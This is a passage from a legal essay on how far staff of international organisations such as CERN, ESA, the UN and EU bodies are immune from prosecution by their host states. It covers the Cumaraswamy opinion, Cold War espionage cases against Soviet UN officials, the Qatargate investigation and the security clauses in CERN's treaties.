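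In *Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur of the Commission on Human Rights* (1999), the ICJ held by fourteen votes to one that Cumaraswamy was immune for what he had said in the interview. Special rapporteurs regularly talk to the press, and the article had quoted him in that role. The Court also held that the Secretary-General's finding creates a presumption, which national courts may set aside only "for the most compelling reasons". The government must pass the finding on to its courts, which must decide on immunity at the outset so that the expert does not have to go through much of the trial from which immunity is supposed to protect him.

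Malaysia had objected that the Secretary-General had no exclusive power to decide the matter and that its own courts could judge it. The objection has some merit, because the head of an organisation who certifies that his own expert acted properly has a stake in the answer. The Court partly accommodated the objection by making the presumption rebuttable. A national judge may therefore reject a certificate for a compelling reason, but the Court did not explain what would count as one.

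CERN is not part of the United Nations, and neither opinion binds a court in a case about CERN's personnel. A judge in Geneva or Lyon might find the reasoning persuasive, since the immunities serve the same purpose, but might also object that the Protocol and the Swiss agreement contain no such presumption and leave disagreements to arbitration. A statement by CERN's Director-General that a physicist had acted officially would be good evidence for the defence, but is far from certain to end the case.

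### Waiver and the duty to waive

Under article 13 of the Protocol, the Director-General can waive an official's immunity, and CERN's Council can waive the Director-General's. They must do so when the immunity would impede the course of justice and waiving it would not harm its purpose. Gröniger-Voss's remark that CERN would consider only its own interest omits the first of these conditions. CERN's interest can be a reason to refuse a waiver, but CERN must also consider whether the immunity would impede justice.

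Article 22 of the Swiss agreement similarly gives the Director-General "the right and the duty" to waive an official's immunity when he considers that it obstructs justice and that CERN can give it up without damage to its interests. The Protocol has no equivalent of "when he considers", so arbitrators in a dispute under it could ask whether the conditions for a waiver existed. In a dispute with Switzerland, they might have to ask only whether the Director-General had made a defensible judgement. If the Director-General is charged, article 22 gives the Council the power to waive his immunity but does not state a duty to do so. The French rule is in article XV of the Status Agreement, which, according to Taittinger's summary, indicates when immunity could be lifted and inviolability suspended.

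If CERN refuses to waive an official's immunity, both the Protocol and the Swiss agreement oblige it to provide some other means of settling the dispute. That can work for a libel claim or an unpaid bill, but it is little use to a prosecutor because CERN cannot put anyone on trial.

Geneva's supervisory authority for debt enforcement dealt with a waiver of immunity in 1964. The debtor was the wife of a senior CERN official, though the case is sometimes listed as being about the official himself. According to vLex's *CERN Senior Official Immunity Case* (1964), Mrs L had separated from her husband and owed a lawyer for his work in the matrimonial proceedings. The debt office summoned her to pay in 1963, and she eventually paid part of the bill. When the lawyer asked the office to enforce the rest in November 1964, she claimed diplomatic immunity. The office cancelled the summons, and the lawyer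 complained to the supervisory authority.

On 11 December the authority held that the husband's immunity under the 1955 agreement, which the Federal Department of Justice and Police had certified, extended to his wife although they lived apart. But it also held that an earlier waiver for the original court proceedings covered the debt case that grew out of them, so the summons was valid. Enforcement had to wait until CERN decided on a further request for waiver.

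A cantonal ruling on a lawyer's bill is weak precedent for a criminal case, and this one concerned the special status of senior officials, not functional immunity. It does show that the host state's government certified the husband's immunity and that the authority left the next waiver to CERN. Nobody had to decide whether the act was official, because that question does not arise for people with diplomatic-style immunity.

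### France's new agreement with the European Space Agency

France has recently negotiated these questions again, this time with the European Space Agency (ESA), which has its headquarters in Paris. They signed an agreement in March 2023, and the government submitted it to parliament in December 2025 in the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation de l'accord* (2025). Parliament has to approve it partly because it departs from ordinary French criminal law. ESA already had immunities under an annex to its 1975 founding convention, and when asked for a headquarters agreement, France had long replied that one would add nothing.

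For most staff it adds little protection from prosecution, because article 14 refers back to the immunities in the 1975 annex. Senior staff (grade A5 and above) gain more. Under article 15 they have the immunities of diplomats, except for traffic offences and accidents, if they are neither French nor permanent residents of France. According to the deputy Alexis Jolly's *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des affaires étrangères* (2026), a diplomat's protection includes immunity from criminal jurisdiction and the inviolability of the person, home and private papers. A senior German engineer at ESA in Paris would thus have the personal inviolability that an ordinary CERN physicist lacks.

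The exception for permanent residents is broad, covering anyone who had lived in France for more than six months before starting work at an ESA site there. If the same engineer had spent a year at a laboratory in Toulouse before joining the agency, she would fall under it. According to the government's impact study, 375 ESA staff are accredited in France, and the French dual nationals and permanent residents among them receive only a certificate of their functions, with "limited immunities" and no tax or customs privileges. Hicheur, a dual national, would have been in this group had he worked for ESA.

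Under Article 22 of the new agreement, the immunities exist for the benefit of the agency, not individuals, but the article contains no procedure for waiving them. Any duty to waive has to come from the 1975 annex. Disputes go to arbitration, as at CERN.

These immunity rules caused little argument. The negotiations had stalled for years over how to tax the other income of ESA's staff. The first deputies to speak in the committee debate, which Jolly's report reproduces, talked about launchers, satellite navigation and German competition, and one complained about the tax exemptions. France wanted the agreement largely because it competes with other countries to host international organisations. That competition gives an organisation some bargaining power over the status of its staff before it settles in a country, but less once it has built its laboratories there.

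### Two charges, five people

Suppose Swiss prosecutors bring two kinds of charge, one over a private email threatening a politician and the other over a safety report, written as part of the job, that a supplier considers criminally defamatory. The table applies the 1955 agreement and assumes that nobody has waived immunity.

| Person | Threat in a private email | Libel in a work document | Who could waive |
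|---|---|---|---|
| Director-General | Immune while in office | Immune, also after leaving office | CERN's Council |
| Foreign staff scientist | No immunity | Immune | Director-General |
| User | No immunity | Immune if Switzerland accepts the user as an official or expert | Director-General, if there is any immunity |
| Contractor's worker | No immunity | No immunity | Nobody; there is nothing to waive |
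| Swiss staff scientist | No immunity | Immune, like a foreign colleague | Director-General |

The results would probably be similar in France, though the user would have a somewhat stronger case. In either case, the contractor's worker who wrote the report could be tried, but a prosecutor might need CERN's cooperation to use the report as evidence, because documents that belong to CERN are inviolable under article 4 of the Swiss agreement.

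Real cases can fall between the two columns. A staff scientist might send an unfinished safety report to a journalist from her private account. She wrote the report at work, but the charge would be about sending it. Cumaraswamy's interview counted as official because talking to the press was part of a rapporteur's work. The scientist would need to show something similar, for instance that CERN had asked her to answer journalists' questions. Her use of a private account would matter less than whether sending the report was part of her job. Prosecutors can use the same reasoning in an espionage case, since passing documents to a foreign intelligence service is not part of anyone's job at a laboratory.

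## When host states have prosecuted employed officials

American courts had to decide several times during the Cold War whether spying could count as official work. The Soviet Union sent people with diplomatic rank to New York to work in the Secretariat, the permanent staff of the United Nations, and American prosecutors accused some of them of espionage. Unlike Hicheur, these men had contracts with the organisation itself, so the rules on officials clearly applied to them.

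| Official | Post in the UN Secretariat | Arrest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valentin Gubitchev | Engineer in buildings maintenance | March 1949 | Conviction in 1950; departure in place of a 15-year sentence |
| Igor Melekh | Chief of the Russian language section | October 1960 | End of the prosecution in 1961, on condition that he leave the country |
| Valdik Enger | Political affairs officer | May 1978 | Conviction and 50-year sentence; exchange in 1979 |
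| Rudolf Chernyayev | Administrative officer for training and examinations | May 1978 | Same as Enger |
| Gennadi Zakharov | Scientific affairs officer | August 1986 | No-contest plea; departure in September 1986 |

### How the FBI built its cases

The FBI reached Gubitchev through Judith Coplon, an American analyst at the Justice Department. Decoded Soviet cables had drawn its attention to her. Agents tapped her telephones, followed her to New York and arrested her there with Gubitchev on 4 March 1949. After Gubitchev had left the country, an appeals court overturned her conviction, partly because the agents had no arrest warrant and partly because the trial judge had kept some of the wiretap records from her lawyers.

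Prosecutors accused Melekh and another man, Willie Hirsch, of recruiting a US citizen to collect maps, photographs and other information about military installations. According to *United States v. Melekh* (S.D.N.Y. 1960), the indictment listed thirteen acts, including three cash payments by Melekh and his acceptance of a map and photographs. This detail suggests that someone involved was talking to the FBI. Judge Herlands did not address this because he only had to decide whether to send the two men to Illinois for trial.

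The most complete record is of the case against Enger and Chernyayev, *United States v. Enger* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, 1978). In August 1977 a US Navy officer took a cruise from New York to Bermuda on a Soviet passenger ship. By the end of the month he was reporting to the FBI, and over the following months he gave filmed documents to his Soviet contacts under the FBI's supervision.

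On 11 March 1978 a man calling himself "Jim" rang the officer at a public telephone beside a New Jersey motorway and told him to look under the shelf, where a container held written instructions to go to a lighting pole in South Amboy. There the officer picked up a coffee can containing $3,000 and a letter asking for material on submarine detection at the next delivery, and left a milk carton of film. About a minute later, FBI agents watched Enger drive up with Vladimir Zinyakin, who got out and took the carton. Zinyakin was a third secretary at the Soviet government's mission to the UN, which is not part of the Secretariat.

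At that delivery, on 20 May, agents seized another carton of film from Zinyakin and arrested Enger and Chernyayev, who were waiting in the car. Prosecutors considered all three men part of one conspiracy, but Zinyakin had diplomatic immunity, so agents did not arrest him and only the two UN employees went to jail.

Zakharov, a physicist, tried to buy technical documents from a Guyanese student who worked for an American defence contractor. The student had been reporting to the FBI, whose agents arrested Zakharov in Queens. A week later Soviet security officers in Moscow arrested the American journalist Nicholas Daniloff and accused him of spying. By the end of September both men had gone home, and Moscow had also agreed to release the dissident Yuri Orlov. Enger and Chernyayev had gone home in 1979 in exchange for five imprisoned Soviet dissidents.

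The Soviet Union could bargain because it held prisoners whom the United States wanted released. An official from a small, friendly member state could not expect the same help, because that state would be unlikely to jail an American journalist to get the official back.

### Why diplomatic rank did not help

In the cases of Gubitchev, Melekh, Enger and Chernyayev, the Soviet ambassador wrote to the court that the accused held diplomatic rank in Moscow and had kept it while working at the UN. Defence lawyers argued that international law therefore protected the men as diplomats. They did not argue that the men had been doing UN work when they met their alleged contacts.

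Gubitchev had the best documents, including a diplomatic passport and a diplomatic visa from the American embassy in Moscow. The Soviet foreign ministry classed his UN job as "a mission of long duration". But he had sworn the UN's staff oath not to take instructions from any government. *United States v. Coplon* (1949), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, records that he at first refused a lawyer and would not plead, so the court entered a plea of not guilty for him.

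After Gubitchev hired a lawyer, Judge Ryan of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York heard his immunity claim again in *United States v. Coplon* (1950). Ryan held that diplomatic immunity requires both diplomatic status and a close connection with the work of a diplomatic mission, but Gubitchev maintained buildings. His visa was weak evidence of immunity because American embassies issued such visas to several kinds of people who lacked it. Ryan also held that courts could not question the State Department's certificate denying Gubitchev diplomatic status.

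In Melekh's case Herlands considered the wording of the UN Charter. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had promised its officials "diplomatic" privileges when they were on League business. The Charter's drafters deliberately dropped that word and gave officials only the immunities necessary for the independent exercise of their functions. In 1945 Congress had likewise limited immunity from legal process to official acts. Moscow could have sought full protection for Melekh by making him a member of its UN mission, but that would have needed American agreement.

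By 1978 the United States had also joined the UN's 1946 convention on privileges and immunities, but Enger and Chernyayev's claim to immunity also failed. Judge Lacey wrote that espionage was "of course" not among their functions. He added that the United States let the UN choose its staff without American approval in return for limits on their immunity. If rank conferred in Moscow were enough for immunity, he reasoned, hostile governments could place intelligence officers in junior UN posts and know that no American court could try them.

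Lacey took part of this argument from *United States v. Fitzpatrick* (1963), in which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York warned of opening "the flood gates for the entry of saboteurs". That case concerned a member of Cuba's UN mission who was not a UN employee. In *United States v. Egorov* (1963), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York rejected a similar claim from a Soviet employee in the UN's personnel section.

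Enger and Chernyayev won one motion, which did not concern immunity. The warrants for their cars let agents take "espionage paraphernalia" without defining the term, and the agents took blank paper, pencils and a Carter-Mondale campaign button. Lacey excluded all the evidence from the cars under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches.

Diplomatic inviolability kept Zinyakin out of jail, but it did less for his colleagues, the two defendants. Lacey first excluded the film that agents had taken from Zinyakin, then admitted it because he decided that a diplomat has no right to keep stolen defence documents. He found that the agents had breached Zinyakin's inviolability by taking some other items, but he let prosecutors use those too, because the defendants could not rely on another man's immunity.

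### Could a host call official work espionage?

These rulings create a problem because a judge normally decides on immunity before the trial, when the facts are still in dispute. If espionage is never an official function, a prosecutor can largely defeat the immunity by choosing that charge. The court may then find out whether the official was doing her job only at the trial that the immunity was supposed to prevent.

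This could happen in the department where Enger worked, which provided staff for disarmament talks and for the Security Council's Military Staff Committee. An official there who is writing a paper on naval arms control might ask an American officer about submarine detection and be given a restricted report. She may have done nothing outside her duties. But the American espionage statute covers anyone who obtains defence information with reason to believe it will be used to the advantage of any foreign nation, and her paper will go to dozens of them. Lacey held that an indictment did not have to allege that the information was secret, although its secrecy would be relevant at trial as evidence of intent.

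Judge Herlands wrote that Melekh would have had complete immunity if the alleged acts had been ancillary to his UN work. Judge Lacey noted that Enger and Chernyayev had not explained why their UN duties took them to New Jersey so often. An official with a real explanation would therefore have a much better case than they did.

She would also need the organisation's support. The UN's Legal Counsel described the two men's posts to the New Jersey court and said that they remained officials, on special leave with full pay, but he did not say that they had acted for the UN. Under the International Court of Justice's later opinion in the Cumaraswamy case, a statement from the Secretary-General that an official had acted for the UN would carry considerable weight.

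The outcome would also depend on how far the court deferred to its own government. Ryan accepted the State Department's decision on whether Gubitchev was a diplomat. Lacey acknowledged in a footnote that the case for reviewing such a decision was stronger when the government denied someone diplomatic status, but added that courts had generally followed the government even then. Neither judge let the State Department decide whether an act was official. If a court did, the government that wanted the prosecution would also decide whether the accused was immune.

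In the case against Enger and Chernyayev, the FBI had watched months of secret deliveries involving a false name and cash payments, which would be hard to mistake for UN business. A host would struggle to build a comparable case against a disarmament official who had only asked too many questions. But a host that only wanted her to leave would not need a conviction. It could arrest her, argue about immunity for months and then offer to drop the charges if she left, as happened to Melekh.

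### From intelligence to prosecution in Brussels

Belgium hosts most of the European Union's main institutions. In December 2022 its police raided homes in Brussels and found €1.5 million in cash, according to Европейская правда's *Суд Бельгии отклонил заявление о прекращении расследования топ-коррупции в Европарламенте* (2026). The money was in the homes of Eva Kaili, a Greek vice-president of the European Parliament, and Pier Antonio Panzeri, an Italian former member. Prosecutors in the case, which the press called Qatargate, suspected that Qatar and Morocco had paid for political favours.

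Most of the suspects in the Qatargate case were politicians, not employed officials, but the case is relevant because it began with an investigation by the host state's intelligence service, Belgium's State Security. Like most domestic intelligence services, State Security cannot charge anyone, so it had to pass what it knew to prosecutors. They opened a criminal investigation in July 2022 (LaPresse, *Qatargate court of appeal rules immunity remains intact investigation may continue*, 2026). An investigating judge could then order searches and arrests, and the police could gather evidence in a form that a court would accept. Police carried out the raids five months after the criminal investigation opened.

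After the handover, defence lawyers can question the police about a search, but the intelligence service may refuse to explain how it first learned something. In this case prosecutors used State Security's information as evidence as well as to guide detectives, and the defence objected that they should have relied on evidence gathered by the police.

### Who had immunity in Brussels

A protocol to the EU treaties gives members of the European Parliament two kinds of immunity. The first is permanent and covers their votes and the opinions they express in the course of their duties. The second applies while the Parliament is in session. It protects members from detention and legal proceedings in other member states, and in their own country it gives them the same immunity as members of the national parliament. The second immunity does not apply to members caught committing an offence, and the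 Parliament can waive it.

Employed staff have only functional immunity, which covers acts done as part of their duties. Francesco Giorgi, Kaili's partner, worked as a parliamentary assistant. Taking bribes is not part of an assistant's duties, just as passing film to a naval attaché is not part of a UN official's, so he had little immunity to invoke. Panzeri had already left the Parliament, so he no longer had a sitting member's protection from arrest.

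Belgium treated Kaili as caught in the act and arrested her without first asking the Parliament to lift her immunity. Her lawyers and Giorgi's argued that the authorities had manufactured the circumstances that allowed the arrest. The allegation matters because a host state that can arrange for a protected person to be caught in the act can bypass the organisation's power to refuse a waiver.

The European Parliament did not always agree to lift a member's immunity when Belgium had to ask. In December 2025 it refused to lift that of Elisabetta Gualmini, an Italian member, because Belgian prosecutors had not supplied enough evidence, according to Reporter.gr's *Qatargate*. Its legal affairs committee supported lifting the immunity of another Italian member, Alessandra Moretti. An organisation that examines each request separately can therefore make a host state justify its request, at least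 when the person concerned is not already in custody.

### What the challenges achieved

The suspects asked the Brussels Court of Appeal to throw out the prosecution, arguing that investigators had breached parliamentary immunity, collected evidence unlawfully and lacked impartiality. The impartiality complaint was mainly about the first investigating judge, whose son owned a company with the son of a woman implicated in the affair. That judge had already withdrawn from the case. Lemaire (2025), in *Three years after Qatargate scandal broke, court cases still paralysed*, reported that the court would examine the investigation's legality in December 2025.

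The court ruled against them on 18 February 2026. It accepted the evidence from State Security, found no bias in the first judge and agreed that Kaili had no immunity when the police arrested her, as EFE's *Un tribunal belga confirma que la instrucción del Catargate fue imparcial* reported. An independent commission had already approved the use of the intelligence evidence. EFE, relying on a prosecutors' statement, reported that the court had rejected every defence request, but LaPresse, citing the newspaper Le Soir, wrote that it had rejected most of the objections. LaPresse's version may be safer, because the prosecutors had an interest in describing their victory as complete.

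The court also held that the investigation had not violated the immunities of Kaili, Marc Tarabella and Andrea Cozzolino. One reason, according to LaPresse, was that State Security's preliminary inquiries had not targeted them directly. This reasoning gives intelligence services wide latitude, because someone with immunity has to talk to people without it, such as former colleagues, relatives and lobbyists. If a service may watch those people and keep what it learns about the protected person, immunity gives little protection against surveillance.

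So far the defence has done little except delay the case. Kaili, Giorgi, Panzeri, Tarabella and Cozzolino are accused of corruption, money laundering and participation in a criminal organisation, but more than three years after the raids no trial had begun. All the suspects have denied the accusations, although Panzeri agreed in 2023 to cooperate with prosecutors in return for a lighter sentence. The delay has also damaged Belgium's reputation, and members of the Parliament have criticised how the country handles corruption cases that involve EU institutions. Belgium's federal prosecutor said in 2023 that he had never seen so much pressure in a case, including approaches from foreign judges.

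February's ruling may not settle the case. Newpost's *Εύα Καϊλή* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Kaili called the affair a judicial scandal and said that things in Belgium had started to be put right. Her statement is weak evidence that the prosecution is in trouble, because she is a suspect.

### Suspects outside Belgium, and the EU's own prosecutors

Belgium had more difficulty with Dimitris Avramopoulos, a former European commissioner who now sits in the Greek parliament. The Belgian authorities issued a warrant for his arrest after he twice declined to appear before them. Euronews' *Belgium issues arrest warrant for ex-commissioner Avramopoulos* (2026) reported the warrant in June, while Euractiv's *Qatargate : la police belge interroge un ancien commissaire grec* dated it to August.

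As a member of the Greek parliament, Avramopoulos had immunity in Greece, which stood in Belgium's way. His EU immunity as a former commissioner covered only official acts. Greece lifted his parliamentary immunity on 17 September 2026. By then he had agreed to testify voluntarily, and the Belgians cancelled the warrant and questioned him for two days. Belgian police had been able to arrest Kaili in Brussels during the first raids, but with Avramopoulos in Athens, Belgium needed either his cooperation or Greece's. Much of a host state's advantage over other member states comes from having the organisation's people within reach of its police.

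In December 2025 Belgian police detained Federica Mogherini, a former EU foreign policy chief, over suspected fraud in the award of an EU-funded training programme for diplomats. She was rector of the College of Europe at the time, according to *Three years on, former MEP Kaili still awaits trial* (2025). The European Public Prosecutor's Office, an EU body that prosecutes fraud against the EU budget, ran the investigation and had obtained waivers of immunity for several suspects before the searches began. An organisation with its own prosecutors need not leave the choice of cases entirely to the host. But the EU still relied on Belgian police for the searches and detentions, and few international organisations have prosecutors.

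### Scientific organisations

Scientific organisations seem to have no equivalent of the UN cases. There is no known public report of a host state prosecuting an employed official of CERN, the European Space Agency, ITER (the international fusion project in southern France) or the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, Russia, for espionage or over official work.

This does not prove that host states leave such staff alone. A laboratory and its host may both prefer a quiet resignation to a trial, and a short local court case could easily go unnoticed. Host states also have less reason to prosecute staff at a laboratory such as CERN, which publishes its results. The UN officials in New York were accused of stealing the host's military secrets, and the Brussels suspects of selling political influence, so neither case concerned the organisation's own research. If a laboratory did keep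 valuable secrets, its host might charge staff with espionage for sharing them with their own governments, even though those governments were members of the project. No court has yet had to decide whether a scientist who reports to a member state in this way is spying or doing her job.

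## Police on the site and the host state's security clause

Police who suspect a scientist of spying can wait for her at home, but under CERN's treaties they need CERN's consent to enter the laboratory and find her at work with her files.

### Consent at the door

Article 3 of CERN's 2004 Protocol makes CERN's grounds, buildings and premises inviolable, and only the Director-General or an authorised representative can consent to entry. Article 3 of the 1955 agreement with Switzerland applies the same rule to Swiss officials. Detectives, tax inspectors and bailiffs all need this consent, whatever the purpose of their visit, and a judge's search warrant does not replace it.

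The Protocol's only exception lets officials treat consent as given when a fire or other disaster requires prompt action and there is no practicable way to ask. A search for a suspect is unlikely to count as such a disaster. Article 3 of the Swiss agreement has no such exception, though the official Swiss edition refers readers to letters the two sides exchanged in 1973.

Under article 6 of the Swiss agreement, public authorities may not search or seize CERN's property, wherever it is and whoever holds it. If Geneva police search an engineer's flat, for example, they may take her own phone but should leave a laptop that belongs to CERN.

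In France the protected area is smaller than CERN's land. According to Taittinger, the 1972 revision of the Status Agreement limited inviolability to CERN's premises, fenced land and underground installations. Hugues Saury's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères* (2018), a later French Senate report, states that CERN had about 517 hectares in France, of which only 168 were fenced. On the unfenced two-thirds, French police can stop a physicist as they could on any other land in France, but they would need consent to follow him into a building or a tunnel.

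### No refuge for wanted people

Inviolable premises could become a hiding place. Under article 3(4) of the Protocol, CERN must therefore not let its buildings serve as a refuge for several groups of people:

- anyone the authorities want for committing or attempting a crime, or for having just committed one
- anyone who is the subject of an arrest warrant or a deportation order
- anyone with a criminal conviction from the competent authorities

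This rule places a duty on CERN but gives the police no right to enter. If a wanted man is in the library, the Director-General can let officers in or have him leave through a gate where they are waiting. If the Director-General does neither, CERN breaches the treaty. The state can then protest and go to arbitration, but its police still may not enter without the Director-General's consent.

Article 14 of the Protocol and article 23 of the Swiss agreement also require CERN to help the authorities administer justice, uphold police regulations and prevent abuse of its immunities. This general duty to cooperate makes it hard for a Director-General to refuse entry in an ordinary criminal case. CERN's support for the French police after Hicheur's arrest was consistent with that duty.

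The refuge rule is harder to apply when the charge concerns official work. Suppose a prosecutor obtains a warrant against an engineer over a safety report she wrote for CERN. She has immunity for writing it, but article 3(4) refers to the existence of a warrant and makes no exception for one the state should not have issued. CERN could argue that it is upholding her immunity, not sheltering her from justice. Its position would be stronger if it told the prosecutor this at once and offered to arbitrate, instead of simply letting the engineer stay in her office.

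In France the Status Agreement applies instead of the Protocol, and the Agreement's original 1965 version had a narrower refuge rule. According to André Monteil's *Rapport* to the French Senate (1966), CERN undertook not to shelter anyone wanted for the enforcement of a court decision. That wording would not yet have covered a man whom police were chasing from the scene of a fight. France in turn undertook to protect the site and keep order there. Taittinger's summary of the 1972 revision does not mention the refuge rule.

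### The border inside the fence

Meyrin is the only CERN site that lies across the border, with 49.2 per cent of it in France. A suspect there can therefore leave the country without passing a border post. According to Saury, most of the researchers and nearly all of the administration work at Meyrin.

The *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965), between France and Switzerland, allows each state's authorities to act only on their own part of the site, except as the annexes allow (article III). Under annex 1, if someone commits an offence on one state's part of the site and the matter is urgent, that state's police may take all useful measures on the other part, including arrest and the seizure of evidence. In a *Rapport* to the French National Assembly (2019), the deputy Bruno Fuchs explains that this exception is meant to stop an offence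 and help bring it to trial.

Suppose a man attacks a technician in a workshop on the French part of Meyrin and then walks into an office building on the Swiss part. The procedure would be roughly this:

1. CERN calls the French police and consents to their entering the site.
2. The officers cross the border inside the fence. They do not need Swiss permission because the case is urgent, but France must inform the Swiss authorities immediately. French law governs what the officers do, and they may use their weapons only in self-defence.
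3. With CERN's consent, they enter the office building, arrest the man and seize the tool he used.
4. They hand both over to the Swiss police, and the officers draw up a record in two copies, one for each state. The Swiss police take the man out through a gate on the Swiss side.
5. Switzerland may hold him for 48 hours while it waits for France to request his provisional arrest for extradition. From then on the ordinary rules on extradition and legal assistance apply.

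France can thus get a suspect arrested quickly, but French police cannot take the suspect to a police station in France, because Switzerland keeps custody of anyone arrested on Swiss soil.

The last step, prosecution, depends on the man's nationality. Under article 9 of the annex, if a French or Swiss citizen commits an offence on the other country's part of the site, his own country prosecutes him under its own law. A Swiss attacker would therefore stand trial in Switzerland. A French attacker would have committed the offence in his own country, so France would seek his extradition and try him. France would also try an Italian, because the offence took place in France and the annex has no special rule for other nationalities. The annex also has no rule for someone who holds both French and Swiss citizenship.

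The power also applies only in urgent cases. Otherwise, France has to request Swiss assistance in the usual way. The annex does not define urgency, so the officers on the spot will have to judge it first. And the offence must have taken place on the site, so French police could not have used the annex to fetch Hicheur from a Swiss office over emails he had written at home.

### Whether CERN's consent still matters

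Annex 1 does not mention CERN's consent to an arrest. France or Switzerland might argue that a right to take all useful measures in an emergency includes the right to enter the site without consent. The Swiss agreement somewhat supports this argument, because its requirement for the Director-General's consent covers only Swiss officials, and the officers in the example are French.

The case for consent is stronger. Article III of the Convention requires police who use the annex to respect the rights each state has granted CERN in its own agreement with the organisation, and article 3 of the Swiss agreement begins by making the premises inviolable without qualification. CERN is also not a party to the Franco-Swiss Convention, so the two governments could not use it to take away rights they had promised CERN elsewhere.

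In the case of the attacked technician, the Director-General would almost certainly consent to police entry within minutes. The consent requirement is more useful to CERN when the police want broader access. CERN could admit officers to one room but not the whole floor, or send a lawyer to object if they try to take the organisation's documents. It could also refuse entry if the alleged offence were really an official decision that the host state disliked.

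Under article 2 of the annex, CERN's Director-General may also ask either state's police officers to protect the site or restore order. In an urgent case, those officers have the same powers of arrest and seizure across the internal border.

Article VII of the Convention also allows any duly qualified French agent on an official mission, in uniform or not, to travel freely to CERN through the Swiss entrance by the road that links Saint-Genis and Meyrin. The agent must show papers that prove his identity, position and mission. This wording could cover an intelligence officer, but one who wanted to remain unnoticed would be unlikely to show such papers. The article is best read as a right to use a Swiss road and gate, which does not affect CERN's right to refuse entry.

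Under article XI, the two hosts must also tell each other what they know about CERN's special situation or legal status on their territories if it could affect decisions under the Convention. This probably covers plans for a security measure on the site, but not a general file on a physicist's private life. The Convention gives CERN's other members no right to this information, so they may learn less about such plans than the hosts do.

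### What the security clauses preserve

Each of CERN's main agreements has a security clause, but the clauses differ in their wording and in how much a state must consult CERN. The table includes the *Agreement between the Swiss Federal Council, the Government of the French Republic* (2016), a UN-registered treaty on rescue operations between CERN and its two host states.

| Text | Who judges the need | Contact with CERN | Disputes |
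|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss agreement, article 26 | Federal Council | As quickly as circumstances permit | Three arbitrators |
| French Status Agreement, article XXII | French government, apparently | None in Taittinger's summary | Arbitration, under the 1965 version |
| 2004 Protocol, article 15 | The state concerned | As quickly as circumstances allow, unless impracticable | Three arbitrators |
| Franco-Swiss Convention, article V | Each state's civil or military authorities | Optional | France and Switzerland only |
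| 2016 emergency agreement, article 8 | As in the Swiss and French agreements | As in the Swiss and French agreements | One arbitrator, if talks and mediation fail |

The state always decides first whether measures are necessary. Article 26 of the Swiss agreement applies when the Federal Council, the Swiss government, considers precautions necessary. Article V of the Franco-Swiss Convention states this more directly, since each state's authorities take all the measures they judge necessary. But that article governs relations between the two states and does not give either of them new powers against CERN.

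CERN's right to consultation is limited. Under article 26, Switzerland must contact CERN so that the two can agree on how to protect CERN's interests, but it does not need CERN's agreement to take the security measure itself. If Switzerland decided to keep an engineer away from an accelerator, CERN could discuss how to replace her and who would take charge of her equipment, but it could not veto the decision. Switzerland may also contact CERN only after acting, if circumstances do not permit an earlier call.

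France's duties to CERN are less certain. Taittinger's summary of article XXII mentions France's right to take useful measures and CERN's duty to cooperate, but no duty to consult. The 2016 agreement, however, preserves security measures "in the manner described" in both host-state clauses, which suggests that the French clause also sets out some procedure.

Under the 2016 agreement, CERN normally commands a rescue operation on its site, but if the host state itself judges that the emergency endangers its security, it takes command and informs CERN without delay. It must still consult CERN about its methods and take the reply into account. Rescue services may also enter on their own initiative after a serious accident, a fire or a similar event, and the agreement treats the Director-General's consent as given. Fuchs told the deputies on his committee that rescue services would come only when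 CERN called, but his report states that they need no prior authorisation, and the text of the treaty supports the report.

These rules are for firefighters and medics, and police could not easily use them to justify an arrest. If a scientist threatened to blow up a laboratory, the host state might be able to take command of the rescue operation, but police would again need CERN's consent to search her office the following week.

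### Could arbitrators review a security measure?

Article 28 of the Swiss agreement does not exclude security measures from arbitration. The Protocol's arbitration clause is similarly broad and makes the award final and binding. The Swiss agreement does not state whether its tribunal's decision binds the parties.

Arbitrators would probably hesitate to replace the Federal Council's assessment of a threat with their own, especially if the evidence came from secret intelligence. They could more easily decide whether security was the real reason, whether the measure was a precaution and whether Switzerland had contacted CERN as soon as it could. If the Federal Council expelled a physicist after a dispute about CERN's budget and called this a security measure, the arbitrators should not uphold the expulsion just because the Council has the right to judge threats.

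By the time CERN had appointed an arbitrator and won its case, the physicist might have left the country and found another job.

### The broad and the narrow reading

On the broad reading, a security clause overrides every other article. Under the opening words of the Swiss clause, nothing in the agreement affects the right to take useful precautions, and the Protocol is equally sweeping. If this reading is correct, a government that believes its security is at stake may enter CERN's buildings without consent, read the organisation's documents and arrest a CERN official over something she did at work. The duty to contact CERN would fit this reading, because an organisation needs help to protect its interests only if the measures are likely to harm them.

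On the narrow reading, the clauses preserve only the host's power to prevent harm, because they refer to precautions or precautionary measures. Detaining a man on his way to sabotage a cooling system is a precaution, but putting him on trial a year later is punishment, and the ordinary rules on immunity should govern it. The purpose of the agreement also supports this reading. Under article 22 of the Swiss agreement, immunities exist to secure CERN's free functioning and the complete independence of its staff "en toute circonstance" (in all circumstances). They would do little to secure either if a host could suspend them by declaring a security interest.

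The narrow reading is more convincing for prosecutions than for entry to the site. If police believed that a bomb was about to go off in a CERN building and could not reach the Director-General, it would be odd to read the treaty as requiring them to wait outside. The broad reading is weakest when there is time to ask, because the host can then normally protect itself without breaching CERN's rights, for example by obtaining consent, requesting a waiver of immunity or arresting the suspect off the site.

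### How the clauses have worked in practice

France, Switzerland and CERN have used the security clauses as a basis for radiation safety. An accelerator can make nearby equipment radioactive, and the French word *sécurité* can refer to protection from accidents as well as from enemies. When CERN (2010) put a draft agreement on radiation before its Council, it explained that it cooperated with its hosts to keep its activities from harming their security. The draft cites article 26 of the Swiss agreement and article XXII of the French one as part of its legal basis.

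The radiation safety agreement between CERN, France and Switzerland replaced separate arrangements that had led to different rules for the two parts of a single machine. The three parties were to meet at least twice a year, and French and Swiss safety authorities were to visit the site on dates agreed with CERN. The parties signed the agreement in November 2010, and it took effect on 16 September 2011, according to *Protection against ionising radiation and the safety of CERN's facilities* (2011), a notice from ASN, the French nuclear safety authority.

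Article 10 of the draft preserves the hosts' right to take appropriate security measures, "which may include requesting CERN to suspend the operation of its Facilities". The article mentions a request, not an order, even though a radiation accident could hurt people well beyond the site. This is modest evidence for the narrow reading, but it is not conclusive, because a request is only one example of the measures the hosts may take.

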